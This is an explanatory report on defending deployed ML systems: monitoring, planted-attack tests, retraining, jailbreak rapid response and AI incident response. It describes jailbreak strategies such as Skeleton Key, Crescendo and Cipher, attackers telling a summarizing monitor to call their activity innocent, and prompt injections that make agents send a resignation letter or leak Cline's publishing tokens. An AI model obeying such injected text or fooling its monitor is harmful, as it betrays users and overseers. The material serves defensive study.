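Suppose the payment company's first filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of ordinary payments. It sends about 205,000 payments, including 4,750 attacks, to a slower model, which catches 95% of those attacks and flags 1% of the ordinary payments it receives. Reviewers then get about 6,500 cases, of which 69% are real attacks, and reviewing them costs about $22,000. If the slower model costs one cent per payment, running it only on the flagged payments costs about $2,000, compared with $100,000 for all payments.

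As with the second checks described earlier, this assumes that the first filter and the slower model make unrelated mistakes. If the slower model flagged 20% instead of 1% of the ordinary payments it received, only about 10% of the reviewers' cases would be real attacks. The slower model also never receives attacks that the first filter misses, so the company still needs the random audits.

Lee and colleagues' detector of near-copies has two stages. One finds groups of similar queries, and the other checks whether the model's scores depend on earlier scores, as they would if an attacker were reacting to the answers. In their tests, the detector had a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading detector, and caught slightly more attacks. But 6% would still be far too high if the payment company had to review every alert by hand.

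Known material is the easiest to filter. Comparing uploaded files with hashes of known images takes little computation, but it can only find images that someone has already identified. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic filed 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material that it had found this way, and a classifier for new material led to another 2,018.

### Monitoring language models

Operators of language models can review conversations and tool calls afterwards, as well as block some in real time. Later review can use more context and catch misuse that looks harmless in any one exchange. For example, a request to click a button on a website may be part of an ordinary software test, or one of thousands of clicks meant to defraud advertisers.

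*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns when Claude operates a computer. A language model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the original can run to hundreds of thousands. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on what the user is doing and how harmful it may be. The report cites specific interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the report indicates possible misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others.

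Staff judged 96% of the summaries of individual interactions accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though nobody had listed this as a harm to look for. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Sumers and colleagues don't say how much misuse the system missed. Reviewers start with users the system has flagged, so they may never notice someone whose activity it summarises as harmless. Reading other users' conversations would reveal some of these cases, but Sumers and colleagues consider this impractical at such a scale and a possible threat to privacy. The summarising model also reads text written by attackers, who could include instructions to describe their activity as innocent. Anthropic keeps the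 exact summarising prompt secret to make this harder.

Later reports describe some of what monitoring catches. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), almost none of these operations involved the company's most capable models. This could mean that those models are better protected, that fewer criminals have access to them, or that their misuse is harder to notice.

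Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because it had enough detail about them to assess the attackers' techniques. It then extended its classifiers and probes to cover high-risk behaviour it had found in the analysis.

These reports contain only the operations that someone found, so they can't show what share of misuse the monitoring catches. They do suggest some gaps. After discovering one operation in 2025, Anthropic built a classifier and a new detection method for similar activity (Anthropic, 2025), presumably because the existing ones were too slow or too general. Anthropic also says some of its leads come from intelligence partners and public sources rather than its own tools.

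Prompt injection requires a different search because the account behaving suspiciously belongs to the victim, not the attacker. Monitoring software can compare each tool call with the user's request and flag an assistant that sends an email when the user asked only for a summary. It can also check whether many users' assistants are contacting the same destination. If 40 people's assistants write to one unfamiliar address within an hour, a single malicious message or web page may be responsible. The operator can find that source only if the system recorded which documents each assistant had read.

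### Testing the monitoring with planted attacks

A month without alerts could mean that nobody attacked the model or that the monitoring failed. The operator can test the monitoring by planting known attacks in its own traffic and counting how many lead to an alert. CoSAI recommends testing with simulated prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft, and running timed drills for the people who respond.

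The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, or they may read more carefully than usual. The testers need a separate list of the planted inputs so they can remove them from training data and fraud statistics. They also have to make sure that a planted payment moves no real money and that an injected agent can't harm a real user.

The results are most useful when testers record which stage missed each attack. Suppose that the first filter flags 95 of 100 planted attacks, the slower model flags 90 of those, and reviewers recognise only 60 of the 90. Better software would make little difference until the company gave its reviewers more time or information. Detecting 90 of 100 attacks gives a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95% for the software's true detection rate, so a small change between tests could easily be due to chance.

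Planted attacks can be too easy to spot. An earlier evaluation of Transcend created artificial drift by joining two collections of apps, and Barbero and colleagues found that this drift was much larger than the natural drift in their own data. A test would have the same flaw if every planted attack came from a new account on the company's own network. The testers should use accounts with a normal history, spread some attacks over several weeks and accounts, and include crude tricks as well as computed attacks. To measure false alarms, they should also plant harmless inputs that are nearly identical, such as frames from one camera. The detection rate will still apply only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

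Finally, someone who didn't plan the test should try to reconstruct one of the planted attacks using only the stored records. If the log contains the agent's tool calls but not the web page that caused them, for example, the operator can fix the logging before a real attack.

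## Retraining and patching after new attacks

An operator may update a model to keep up with drift in ordinary inputs, to resist a newly found attack, or to make attackers' knowledge of the model out of date. The purpose determines what the new training data should contain. Recent ordinary examples help with drift, but a model usually needs examples of an attack to learn to resist it.

### Keeping up with drift

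Malware detectors go out of date because criminals keep rewriting their programs. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware authors often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, then revise them until no scanner detects them.

Many published tests don't show this decay because researchers mixed apps from different years before dividing them into training and test sets. The detector could then learn from close relatives of malware that, in real use, wouldn't have appeared yet. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on two published detectors using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. With the years mixed, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

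In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps and tested detectors on the four years after their training data. They also tried retraining each month with correct labels added for the apps the detector was least certain about. The table shows the approximate average F1 over the four years.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over four years | Linear detector | Neural network |
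|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps brought almost half the benefit of labelling all of them, and required only about ten labels a week. A real service would need far more labels, because the researchers sampled their apps from a collection of over 22 million. Labelling only the least certain predictions misses any attack that produces a confident wrong answer, so the operator should also label some randomly chosen inputs.

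Other models may need less frequent updates. Kan and colleagues found much weaker drift in Windows malware and malicious PDFs, although their PDF test covered only ten weeks. An operator can measure its own drift by training a model on old data and testing it on each later month. If accuracy stays acceptable for five months, drift alone probably does not justify monthly retraining.

Updates that correct for drift may do little against deliberate attacks. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors over time against fixed, learned policies for altering malware. Retraining on fresh samples raised the detectors' F1-based score on ordinary malware from 26.7 to 49.8 out of 100. But the success rate of white-box attacks fell only from 99.9% to 98.2%, and that of black-box attacks from 93.9% to 88.5%.

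Adversarial training alone cut the success rate of white-box attacks to 0.1% but raised the ordinary score only to 29.5. *REPLICANT* proposes retraining on both clean and attacked samples, which scored 49.0 with a white-box success rate of 0.6%. An attack designed against the updated detector might do better than these fixed attack policies.

### Making an attacker's knowledge out of date

An attack takes time to prepare and loses its value if the model changes enough to stop it from working. Raff and colleagues therefore suggest regular retraining as a defence, such as every quarter, though they call it a slow way to make attacks expire.

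How much this helps depends on how often an attack survives retraining. Suppose the operator retrains every $T$ days, the attack is ready at a random moment between two updates, and each update leaves it working with probability $q$. On average, the attack then works for

$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{q}{1-q}\,T$$

days. The first term is the average time until the next update, and the second is the extra time from the updates that the attack survives.

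The fraudster in the earlier example spent $10,000 on preparation and gained $15 per attempt. At ten attempts a day, the attack has to work for about 67 days to pay for itself. With quarterly retraining and a 10% chance of surviving each retraining, it would last 55 days on average and lose money. With a 90% chance, it would last 855 days on average and bring in about $128,000.

The most direct evidence comes from software that detects intruders in computer networks. In the draft paper *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) retrained three detectors daily. They attacked each detector using its current gradients, then tested whether attacks based on those gradients still worked one and two days later. The table shows the detectors' accuracy under PGD.

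| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |

The retraining data contained no attacked examples, so this protection came only from the changes in the models. It was incomplete, since the fully connected network missed about 14% of malicious traffic under the two-day-old attack, compared with practically none when it was not attacked.

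The study is also small, covering three days of data from 2018. Its attacks altered the numbers that the detector computes from network traffic, but the study didn't show that real traffic could produce those altered numbers. The linear model's complete recovery is surprising, since attacks often transfer well between similar linear models. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that some attacks may survive updates, and that retraining would probably not affect an attacker who pads network packets at random, because random padding doesn't use gradients.

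The malware results in *REPLICANT* are less encouraging, since unchanged attack policies still defeated the retrained detectors most of the time. An attacker can also prepare for updates by training several substitute models, as the Gmail case showed. Making attackers' knowledge outdated is therefore a useful side effect of retraining for drift, but rarely a sufficient reason to retrain.

### Learning from one example of a jailbreak

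An operator that has seen a new attack can train specifically against it, but may have only a few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence could adapt after one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, they also created variants that the defence had never seen.

| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
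| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request until it succeeds | Also translates or misspells words |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | Part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Also dictates how the answer should begin |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Contains more examples |
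| Crescendo | The conversation leads up to the request gradually | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | The user writes the request in a simple code | Uses Morse code |

The researchers defended three language models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with a classifier that checked the user's prompt. For each strategy, they asked another language model to write 1,000 new jailbreaks in the style of the observed one but with different harmful requests. They then compared five ways to use this material:

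- fine-tune the classifier on the jailbreaks and on harmless prompts
- show the classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it checks a prompt
- train a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- generate text patterns that block matching prompts
- add text to each prompt that counteracts the jailbreak

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. The text patterns also worked well against the original strategies, but much less well against the variants.

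Much of the improvement came from the generated jailbreaks. After fine-tuning without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% after fine-tuning with all 1,000 generated jailbreaks per strategy. Having the strongest model write the jailbreaks instead of the weakest reduced the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady across the models in between.

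Fine-tuning hardly increased refusals of harmless prompts. That result may be too favourable, because the researchers took both the training and test prompts from one collection, WildChat. Peng and colleagues note that the original classifier had probably not been trained on it, so some of the improvement may come from learning what WildChat prompts look like. A company would have to repeat the test on its own traffic.

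The method assumes that the operator can later recognise a successful jailbreak that it couldn't detect in time to block the answer. This is plausible when a thorough check takes too long to run during a conversation. But if the later check also misses the jailbreak, the operator has no example to learn from, and the attack can continue indefinitely.

Even perfect detection afterwards is too late if one answer can cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases. Rapid response suits misuse that requires many exchanges, such as running a long scam, because the operator may be able to block the attack before it does much harm. It also works better if people first try a new jailbreak on minor requests, such as getting the model to swear.

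The three models are now old, and none of the attackers in the test adapted to the new classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the response works might design attacks around it. Adaptive attacks later succeeded against other language-model defences, as described earlier, which makes this concern more serious.

### Searching for attacks before criminals find them

An operator can also look for new attacks before one succeeds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the Atlas browser's agent, which can read web pages, click and type for the user.

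OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker. This model writes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses the record to improve the injection and repeats this several times before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards successful attacks, so the model gets better at finding them.

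OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a realistic attack may involve many actions, and whether it succeeds is clear only at the end. OpenAI says its attacker can lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation.

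OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed, teaching it to ignore the injected instructions and continue the user's task. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model and other safeguards. If it sees criminals use a new technique, it can imitate that technique in the same process.

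OpenAI's automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. It doesn't say how many strategies people found that the attacker missed, which would better show whether the search leaves gaps.

The post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became. It also doesn't report whether the new version refuses more legitimate instructions. Google found with Gemini 2.5 that this kind of training can still leave a serious weakness. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible, and to give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed".

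### Collecting and labelling new examples

The operator needs a fixed procedure for updating the model after an attack, whether the attack comes from a criminal or a tester. The operator collects and labels examples of the attack, adds variants, retrains the model, tests it, releases it to a small share of users, and keeps the previous version ready to restore.

Suspicious inputs should first go into storage that the training software can't read, so that staff have time to check where each example came from and what the correct output would have been. For a language model, staff also have to write or approve a safe response, such as an email summary that ignores instructions hidden in the email.

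Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from users' messages without first holding them in quarantine, and Twitter users taught it to produce racist posts. Restoring an earlier version would not have solved the problem if Tay had kept learning from the same people. A quarantine would have kept users' messages separate from the data Tay learned from.

Even with a delay, attackers can poison a model through its feedback buttons. Suppose 60,000 honest users send a moderation service 90,000 reports in a month, and an attacker sends 20 from each of 500 accounts. The attacker then supplies 10% of the feedback. If the service counts only one report per account, that share falls to 0.8%. To get back to 10%, the attacker would need about 6,700 accounts, which would cost about $33,000 at $5 each.

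Labels can be wrong even when no one has tampered with them, especially for new attacks. *TESSERACT* treated an app as malware if at least four of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it, and as harmless if none did. It cites earlier research finding that the scanners' verdicts take about a year to settle. A company that retrains every month can't wait that long. If it relies on the same scanners, malware revised until no scanner detected it would enter the training data as harmless. The company therefore needs to get some labels another way, such as by running programs and observing what they do.

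Staff should also check a sample of the generated variants to confirm that they still work as attacks, since training on failed ones may cause the model to block harmless inputs. They should keep some real examples out of training for the final test, because if all 1,000 variants imitate one jailbreak's opening sentence, the classifier may learn to recognise only that sentence.

### Retraining without losing old defences

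A model can lose its resistance to an old attack when later training data no longer includes examples of it. In *REPLICANT*, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time after adversarial training was combined with ordinary updates, but almost never after adversarial training alone. Only retraining on both clean and attacked samples kept nearly all the protection.

elShehaby and Matrawy reduced forgetting by combining each day's data with all the earlier days and training on a random sample of the result. This was enough for three days, but over a longer period old attacks would become rare in the sample. Suppose an attack makes up 1,000 of the million examples collected on the first day and never appears again. After ten days of equal size, a random sample of a million would contain only about 100 examples of it. The operator can prevent this by reserving a fixed number of places for each known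 attack.

### Testing and releasing the update

The updated model has to pass tests on the new attack, on old attacks and on ordinary traffic. The operator should compare the old and new models on each input as well as on average. Suppose 300 of 1,000 old attacks succeed against each model, but 50 of the 300 that succeed against the new model failed against the old one. The average success rate is the same even though the new model has 50 new weaknesses, and criminals may still have those attacks.

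Wrongful refusals can go unnoticed in an average in the same way. A classifier trained on coded jailbreaks might refuse programmers who ask about text encoding, while its overall refusal rate hardly changes. The operator should therefore test separately on groups of legitimate users whose inputs resemble the attack. These tests need large samples. If an update doubles the refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about 10 refusals instead of 5, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 100,000, an increase from about 100 to 200 would be clear.

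Releasing the model to a small share of users reveals problems the tests missed, but mostly with ordinary inputs. If the payment company from the earlier examples sends 1% of its payments to the new model, that model receives about 1,900 payments a week, and only about one of them is an attack. The company would notice a sharp rise in blocked customers within days, but it might not notice for months that the model was failing to stop attacks. It can get more evidence by letting the new model score every payment while the old model still makes the decisions.

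It should also assign accounts, not individual payments, to the new model. Otherwise, a fraudster could keep resubmitting a payment until it reached whichever model let it through.

A slow release leaves most users exposed to an attack that the operator already knows about. Another week with the old model could cost the payment company up to $29,000 if the update would stop every attack. A faulty update that misjudged another 2% of ordinary payments would cost about $7,700 over a week of full release. The company could therefore justify a quick release. A service whose mistakes lock people out of their accounts would have more reason to release the update slowly and block the attack in other ways in the meantime.

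To roll back an update, the operator needs the earlier model and the data, settings and thresholds that went with it. A rollback also restores the weakness the update was meant to fix, so the operator may need a temporary rule to block that attack. If the operator is rolling back because of poisoning, it has to return to data from before the poisoning began. A company that keeps only the last three monthly versions would have no clean one if it discovered poisoning that began five months ago.

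### Judging a defence by how fast it adapts

If new attacks keep appearing, it makes sense to measure how quickly a defence recovers as well as how much it resists at first. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) propose this as a research goal in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*. They point to a comparison of defences against many kinds of altered images, in which the best defence was only 3.3% accurate under the attack that was worst for it.

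They call the goal adversarial resilience. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attack types that attackers know at time $t$, $M_t$ the model in use at that time, and $L(M,K)$ the model's error under those attacks. If attackers discover a new type at time $t'$, and $t$ is any earlier time, a resilient defence satisfies

$$L(M_{t'}, K(t)) \le \delta_k$$

$$L(M_{t'}, K(t')) \le \delta_u$$

$$L(M_{t'+\Delta t}, K(t')) \le \delta_k$$

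where $\delta_k$ is the error the operator can tolerate for familiar attacks and $\delta_u$ is a looser limit for new ones. The first condition requires the model to keep resisting old attacks. The second limits the damage from the new attack before anyone has responded to it. The third gives the defender a period $\Delta t$ to bring the new attack under the stricter limit. Throughout, the error on clean inputs must also stay below a limit $\delta_c$.

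For example, an operator might set $\delta_k$ at 10%, $\delta_u$ at 50% and $\Delta t$ at one week. With these settings, a model that resisted a new attack completely but took a year to retrain could fail on the next one, while a weaker model that can be updated quickly might pass.

Dai and colleagues don't offer a method that meets these conditions. They list the obstacles as missing labels, poisoning, forgetting and the large number of examples that adversarial training usually needs. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that generated variants can overcome the need for many examples for some jailbreaks. Dai and colleagues also define an easier version of the problem, in which the defender learns exactly how the new attack works, for instance from a published paper, and can generate labelled examples of it.

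The main objection to relying on fast updates is that they do nothing for people harmed before the update arrives. The looser limit $\delta_u$ explicitly allows some of this harm. That may be reasonable for a spam filter, where the first victims receive a few unwanted emails, but not for a system that could help someone make a weapon or an agent that could empty a customer's bank account. Those systems need limits that work before anyone has seen the attack.

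The two versions of the problem also differ in when $\Delta t$ begins. In the full definition, it begins when attackers discover the attack, but in the easier version it begins when the defender learns of it. The payment company, for example, could lose $173,000 between those two times, while it waits for the first chargebacks. Cutting its retraining time from a week to a day would save about $25,000, while halving the time it takes to notice the attack would save about $86,000.

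## Responding to an incident

When an attack gets through, the operator has to limit the harm before it can repair anything. After an ordinary break-in, investigators look for a defect in the code, repair it and check that the attack no longer works. Microsoft points out in its 2026 guidance that an AI system may have no such defect. A harmful output can come from a combination of training data, retrieved documents and the user's words.

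Because a language model's answers vary, one failed attempt to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. If an injected instruction works one time in five, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time. It takes 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025) adds that an attacker may simply ask a chatbot the right questions rather than break in. Investigators may then find only inputs that the system was built to accept, with no stolen password or malicious program.

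CoSAI's framework, released in November 2025, is the most detailed of three recent guides to AI incident response, with checklists, roles and step-by-step playbooks. Microsoft's guidance is shorter and includes a timetable from the company's own response work. *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, offers a concept for designing systems and leaves detailed procedures for later. It considers how well an operator can observe what an AI system did and how precisely they can control the part that went wrong.

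### Preparing before an attack

The operator should decide in advance who may declare an incident and who may switch off a model. CoSAI suggests the following division of work, which each organisation can adapt.

| Task | Who is accountable | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | Machine learning engineers |
| Investigate | Machine learning engineers | Machine learning engineers |
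| Take the model offline | Incident commander | Machine learning engineers |
| Speak to the public | Legal and compliance staff | Communications staff |
| Write the review afterwards | Incident commander | Machine learning engineers |

Microsoft adds that the commander doesn't need to be the best technical expert, as long as everyone knows who is in charge. CoSAI also has the commander consult the legal team before taking a model offline, and at night this consultation could take hours. An operator can avoid the delay by agreeing in advance on a limit beyond which the person on duty may act alone.

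The payment company from the earlier examples handles about 1,140 payments an hour. If it earns $5 on each, an outage costs about $5,700 an hour. A successful attack costs $500, so a shutdown pays for itself if it prevents more than about 11 attacks an hour. The company could let whoever is on duty switch off the model once confirmed attacks reach 12 an hour. It might set the limit higher if an outage would also drive customers away.

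The company also needs a fallback for the model in the meantime. Reviewing every payment by hand, at five minutes each, would take 95 people at any given time. If hand-written rules approved most payments and sent the riskiest 2% to reviewers, two people would be enough. The company has to test this fallback on real traffic before an incident, because rules that nobody has used for a year may block the wrong customers.

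A company that uses a provider's language model depends on that provider for part of the response. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the model's basic robustness and infrastructure, and the customer responsible for its own prompts, filters and incident detection. The contract should specify whom to call at the provider and which records the provider will supply.

### Confirming and grading the attack

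Staff first check that an alert is real, then work out which systems and people the incident affects. The AI Safety Institute notes that many AI incidents first look like ordinary security incidents, and staff discover the AI's role only when they analyse the cause. For example, a warehouse might report an unexplained shipment before anyone suspects that its planning agent read a malicious document.

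Severity depends on who could be harmed and how. For example, Microsoft considers a model that produces false medical information more serious than one that gets trivia wrong. It also advises companies to add categories for harms such as dangerous instructions, because staff otherwise file these incidents under "other" and lose useful information. Until responders can establish from the records what an agent did after a prompt injection, it is safest to grade the incident by everything the agent had permission to do.

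Staff shouldn't wait until they are certain of an attack before calling for help. If a real attack would cost $20,000 an hour, a half-hour delay would cost $10,000. Waking an engineer for a false alarm might cost $200, so the call is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2%. Microsoft advises companies to make it safe for staff to raise false alarms, since a late warning can do far more damage than an unnecessary one.

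### Choosing how to contain it

The three guides disagree about what to do first. Microsoft recommends stopping the harm and investigating at the same time. CoSAI recommends copying the evidence before containing the attack. The AI Safety Institute is most concerned about stopping too much, and recommends that operators isolate the smallest affected part, such as one outside service or one set of documents, and keep the rest running.

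An operator can avoid much of the disagreement between CoSAI and Microsoft by choosing its first measure carefully. Disabling an agent's email tool destroys no evidence, so staff can do it immediately. CoSAI recommends clearing the agent's memory in systems that remember past conversations. This could erase the attacker's instructions, so staff should copy the memory first. Software that saves the logs, settings and memory with one command would keep this delay very short.

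Isolating the smallest part works only if the operator knows which part is affected. If it doesn't know, it can stop more parts than necessary and restore each one after checking it. The table compares the main choices, with rough estimates of speed for an operator that has prepared and tested each measure.

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts or patterns | Minutes | Blocks honest users who resemble the attacker | New accounts and reworded inputs |
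| Make the model's threshold stricter | Minutes | Blocks more honest inputs | Attacks that the model confidently accepts |
| Disable an agent's tools | Minutes | Stops tasks that need those tools | False or misleading answers |
| Send cases to human reviewers | Hours, unless staff are on call | Delays and staff costs | Attacks that reviewers can't recognise |
| Roll back the model | Minutes to hours | Loses recent improvements | Attacks that also work on the old version |
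| Shut the system down | Minutes | Stops the service for everyone | Attacks on whatever replaces it |

Some measures are cheap for a few hours but expensive if they stay in place. Suppose the payment company starts blocking payments that score above 0.75 instead of 0.80, which normally affects another 2% of payments. It would wrongly block about 23 payments an hour, at a cost of $46 an hour. That is worth paying during a serious attack, but it would add up to about $400,000 over a year.

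Microsoft responds to an incident in three stages. In the first hour, staff block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related attacks and extend the protection to thousands of similar items, mostly with automated tools. They then repair the underlying weakness, which takes longer. Microsoft recommends lists of blocked inputs only as a temporary measure.

For prompt injection, the right measure also depends on where the instruction came from. In one of CoSAI's playbooks, staff suspend the session if the user gave the instruction, filter the retrieved text if a web page contained it, and take the agent offline if someone put it in the agent's own settings. If the agent could read passwords or access keys, staff also have to replace them, because none of the measures in the table stops an attacker from using a stolen key elsewhere.

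The AI Safety Institute wants AI to take over much of incident response, eventually identifying the cause and containing an attack before a person intervenes. This would save time, but most alerts about individual inputs are false, and blocking an account after each one would harm many honest customers. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to make the system shut itself down. An automated responder is safer if it can only take small, reversible steps, such as pausing one tool for ten minutes while it calls an engineer.

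### What a rollback can repair

Rollback works when the weakness comes from something that changed recently. If last week's update made a fraud model ignore account age, the previous version will catch new accounts again. Rollback also removes the effects of poisoned training data if the operator still has the model and data from before the poisoning.

An evasion attack usually exploits a weakness that the model learned from ordinary data. The previous version learned from much the same data and probably has the same weakness, as the *REPLICANT* tests on malware detectors suggest. In that case, rolling back would remove recent improvements without stopping the attack.

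The operator can test whether rolling back to an old version of the model would help by replaying the recorded attacks against that version in an isolated environment. If 4 of 50 attacks succeed, rolling back should help for a while, but if 47 succeed, the operator needs another measure. Even a low success rate may overstate the old version's resistance, because the attacker designed those inputs for the current version and could adjust them for the old one. For a language model, staff should replay each attack many times, since the model's answers vary.

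Rolling back a model may also leave an attacker's instructions in place. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and if an injected instruction is among them, the older model would read it too. The operator therefore has to clean the assistant's notes, and any documents it searches, separately from any rollback.

### Deciding what to rehearse

Suppose an attacker discovers a trick that gets 40 fraudulent payments an hour past the payment company's model. If $r$ is the number of successful attacks an hour, $c$ the cost of each, $t_d$ the time until the company detects the attack and $t_c$ the further time until it contains it, the loss is

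$$\text{loss} = r\,c\,(t_d + t_c) .$$

At $500 per attack, the company loses $20,000 an hour. If it takes 12 hours to detect the attacks and 6 more to contain them, the company loses $360,000 in total. The table shows how much several improvements would save.

| Improvement | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $360,000 | |
| Halve the time to contain | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Block 75% of the attacks one hour after detection | $285,000 | $75,000 |
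| Halve the time to detect | $240,000 | $120,000 |

Halving detection time saves the most here because detection takes longest. An hour saved at either stage is worth $20,000, so the company should look for the hours that are cheapest to save. A timed drill can reveal them. If the software raised an alert after four hours but nobody read it for another eight, having someone on call at night could save up to $160,000, much more than practising the shutdown would.

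The partial block saves more than halving the containment time would, even though it lets a quarter of the attacks continue. This supports Microsoft's practice of applying a rough measure within the first hour. The company should therefore rehearse that measure before it rehearses more complicated repairs.

The value of speed also depends on how the attack develops. If the trick spreads and the rate rises from 10 attacks an hour to 100 after the first 12 hours, the original loss is still $360,000, but halving detection time now saves $300,000. If the attacker instead stops after 10 hours, halving detection time saves nothing, because the company would still not contain the attack until hour 12. Only protections that work without anyone noticing the attack, such as spending limits, help against an attack that short.

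CoSAI recommends holding discussion exercises every quarter in addition to timed drills. It also recommends including the people who would notify regulators. The time limit for notification may start while engineers are still working on the incident.

### Finding the cause

Investigators try to trace the harmful action back to the input that caused it, using the records described in the section on monitoring. Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for doing this with its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services. The playbook uses records from Microsoft's security products that show who started an interaction, when, and which resources it involved. CoSAI lists questions for investigators to answer, such as whether the attacker got past a safeguard and whether the output contained sensitive data.

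The AI Safety Institute gives the example of an invented manufacturer whose planning agent reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods at night without authorisation. The model's developer says the model is working normally, the agent's provider describes an unexpected command, and nobody can say where the command came from. In a second version, software records what the agent reads, finds the instruction in the report and blocks the shipment while other work continues. This outcome depends on the software recognising the instruction as malicious, which tests of injection detectors used with Gemini showed to be difficult.

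Investigators can use a language model to read long logs, but CoSAI warns that attackers can target these tools too and suggests running them in isolation. Investigators should also check important conclusions against the original logs.

Investigators may not find a single cause. Microsoft advises companies to accept this and keep working rather than wait for certainty. For example, the manufacturer could require approval for night shipments without knowing exactly why its agent obeyed the report.

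### Recovering and learning

The operator shouldn't restore full service until it has tried to repeat the attack against the repaired system. If 300 attempts in a row fail, the rule of three puts the remaining success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the versions of the attack that the testers tried. Retraining may be the lasting fix, but controls outside the model can make it safe to restore some of the service earlier. An email assistant might first return with permission only to read and summarise, and regain permission to send a week later.

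Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the response, since one successful test is weak evidence of a fix when a system's outputs vary. During this time, the operator can monitor more closely and keep the temporary controls ready. The operator should also give every emergency rule an end date, so that a strict threshold doesn't keep blocking honest customers long after the attack.

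CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. The people involved write down what happened and when, without blaming anyone, and give each improvement an owner and a deadline. The times they record for detection and containment can replace the guesses in the company's cost calculation.

Long incidents also affect the people who handle them. Staff who respond to AI abuse may have to read violent or sexual material for days. Microsoft recommends planned breaks, proper handovers between shifts and advice from content moderation teams, which have more experience with this work. These measures also protect the response, because exhausted staff make mistakes.

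### An exploited flaw: Cline

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent that developers install on their computers. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. On 21 December 2025, the company had set up an AI agent to sort issues, the problem reports that people submit on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked.

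An attacker could put instructions in the title of an issue and have the agent carry them out. The agent had little authority of its own, but the software that published new versions of Cline reused stored files that the agent could also affect. An attacker could plant files there to steal the keys, called tokens, for publishing new versions under Cline's name.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. He received no answer, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline of the case, records that Cline also ignored his last email on 7 February. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. Staff thought they had finished because a management page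 showed no active tokens.

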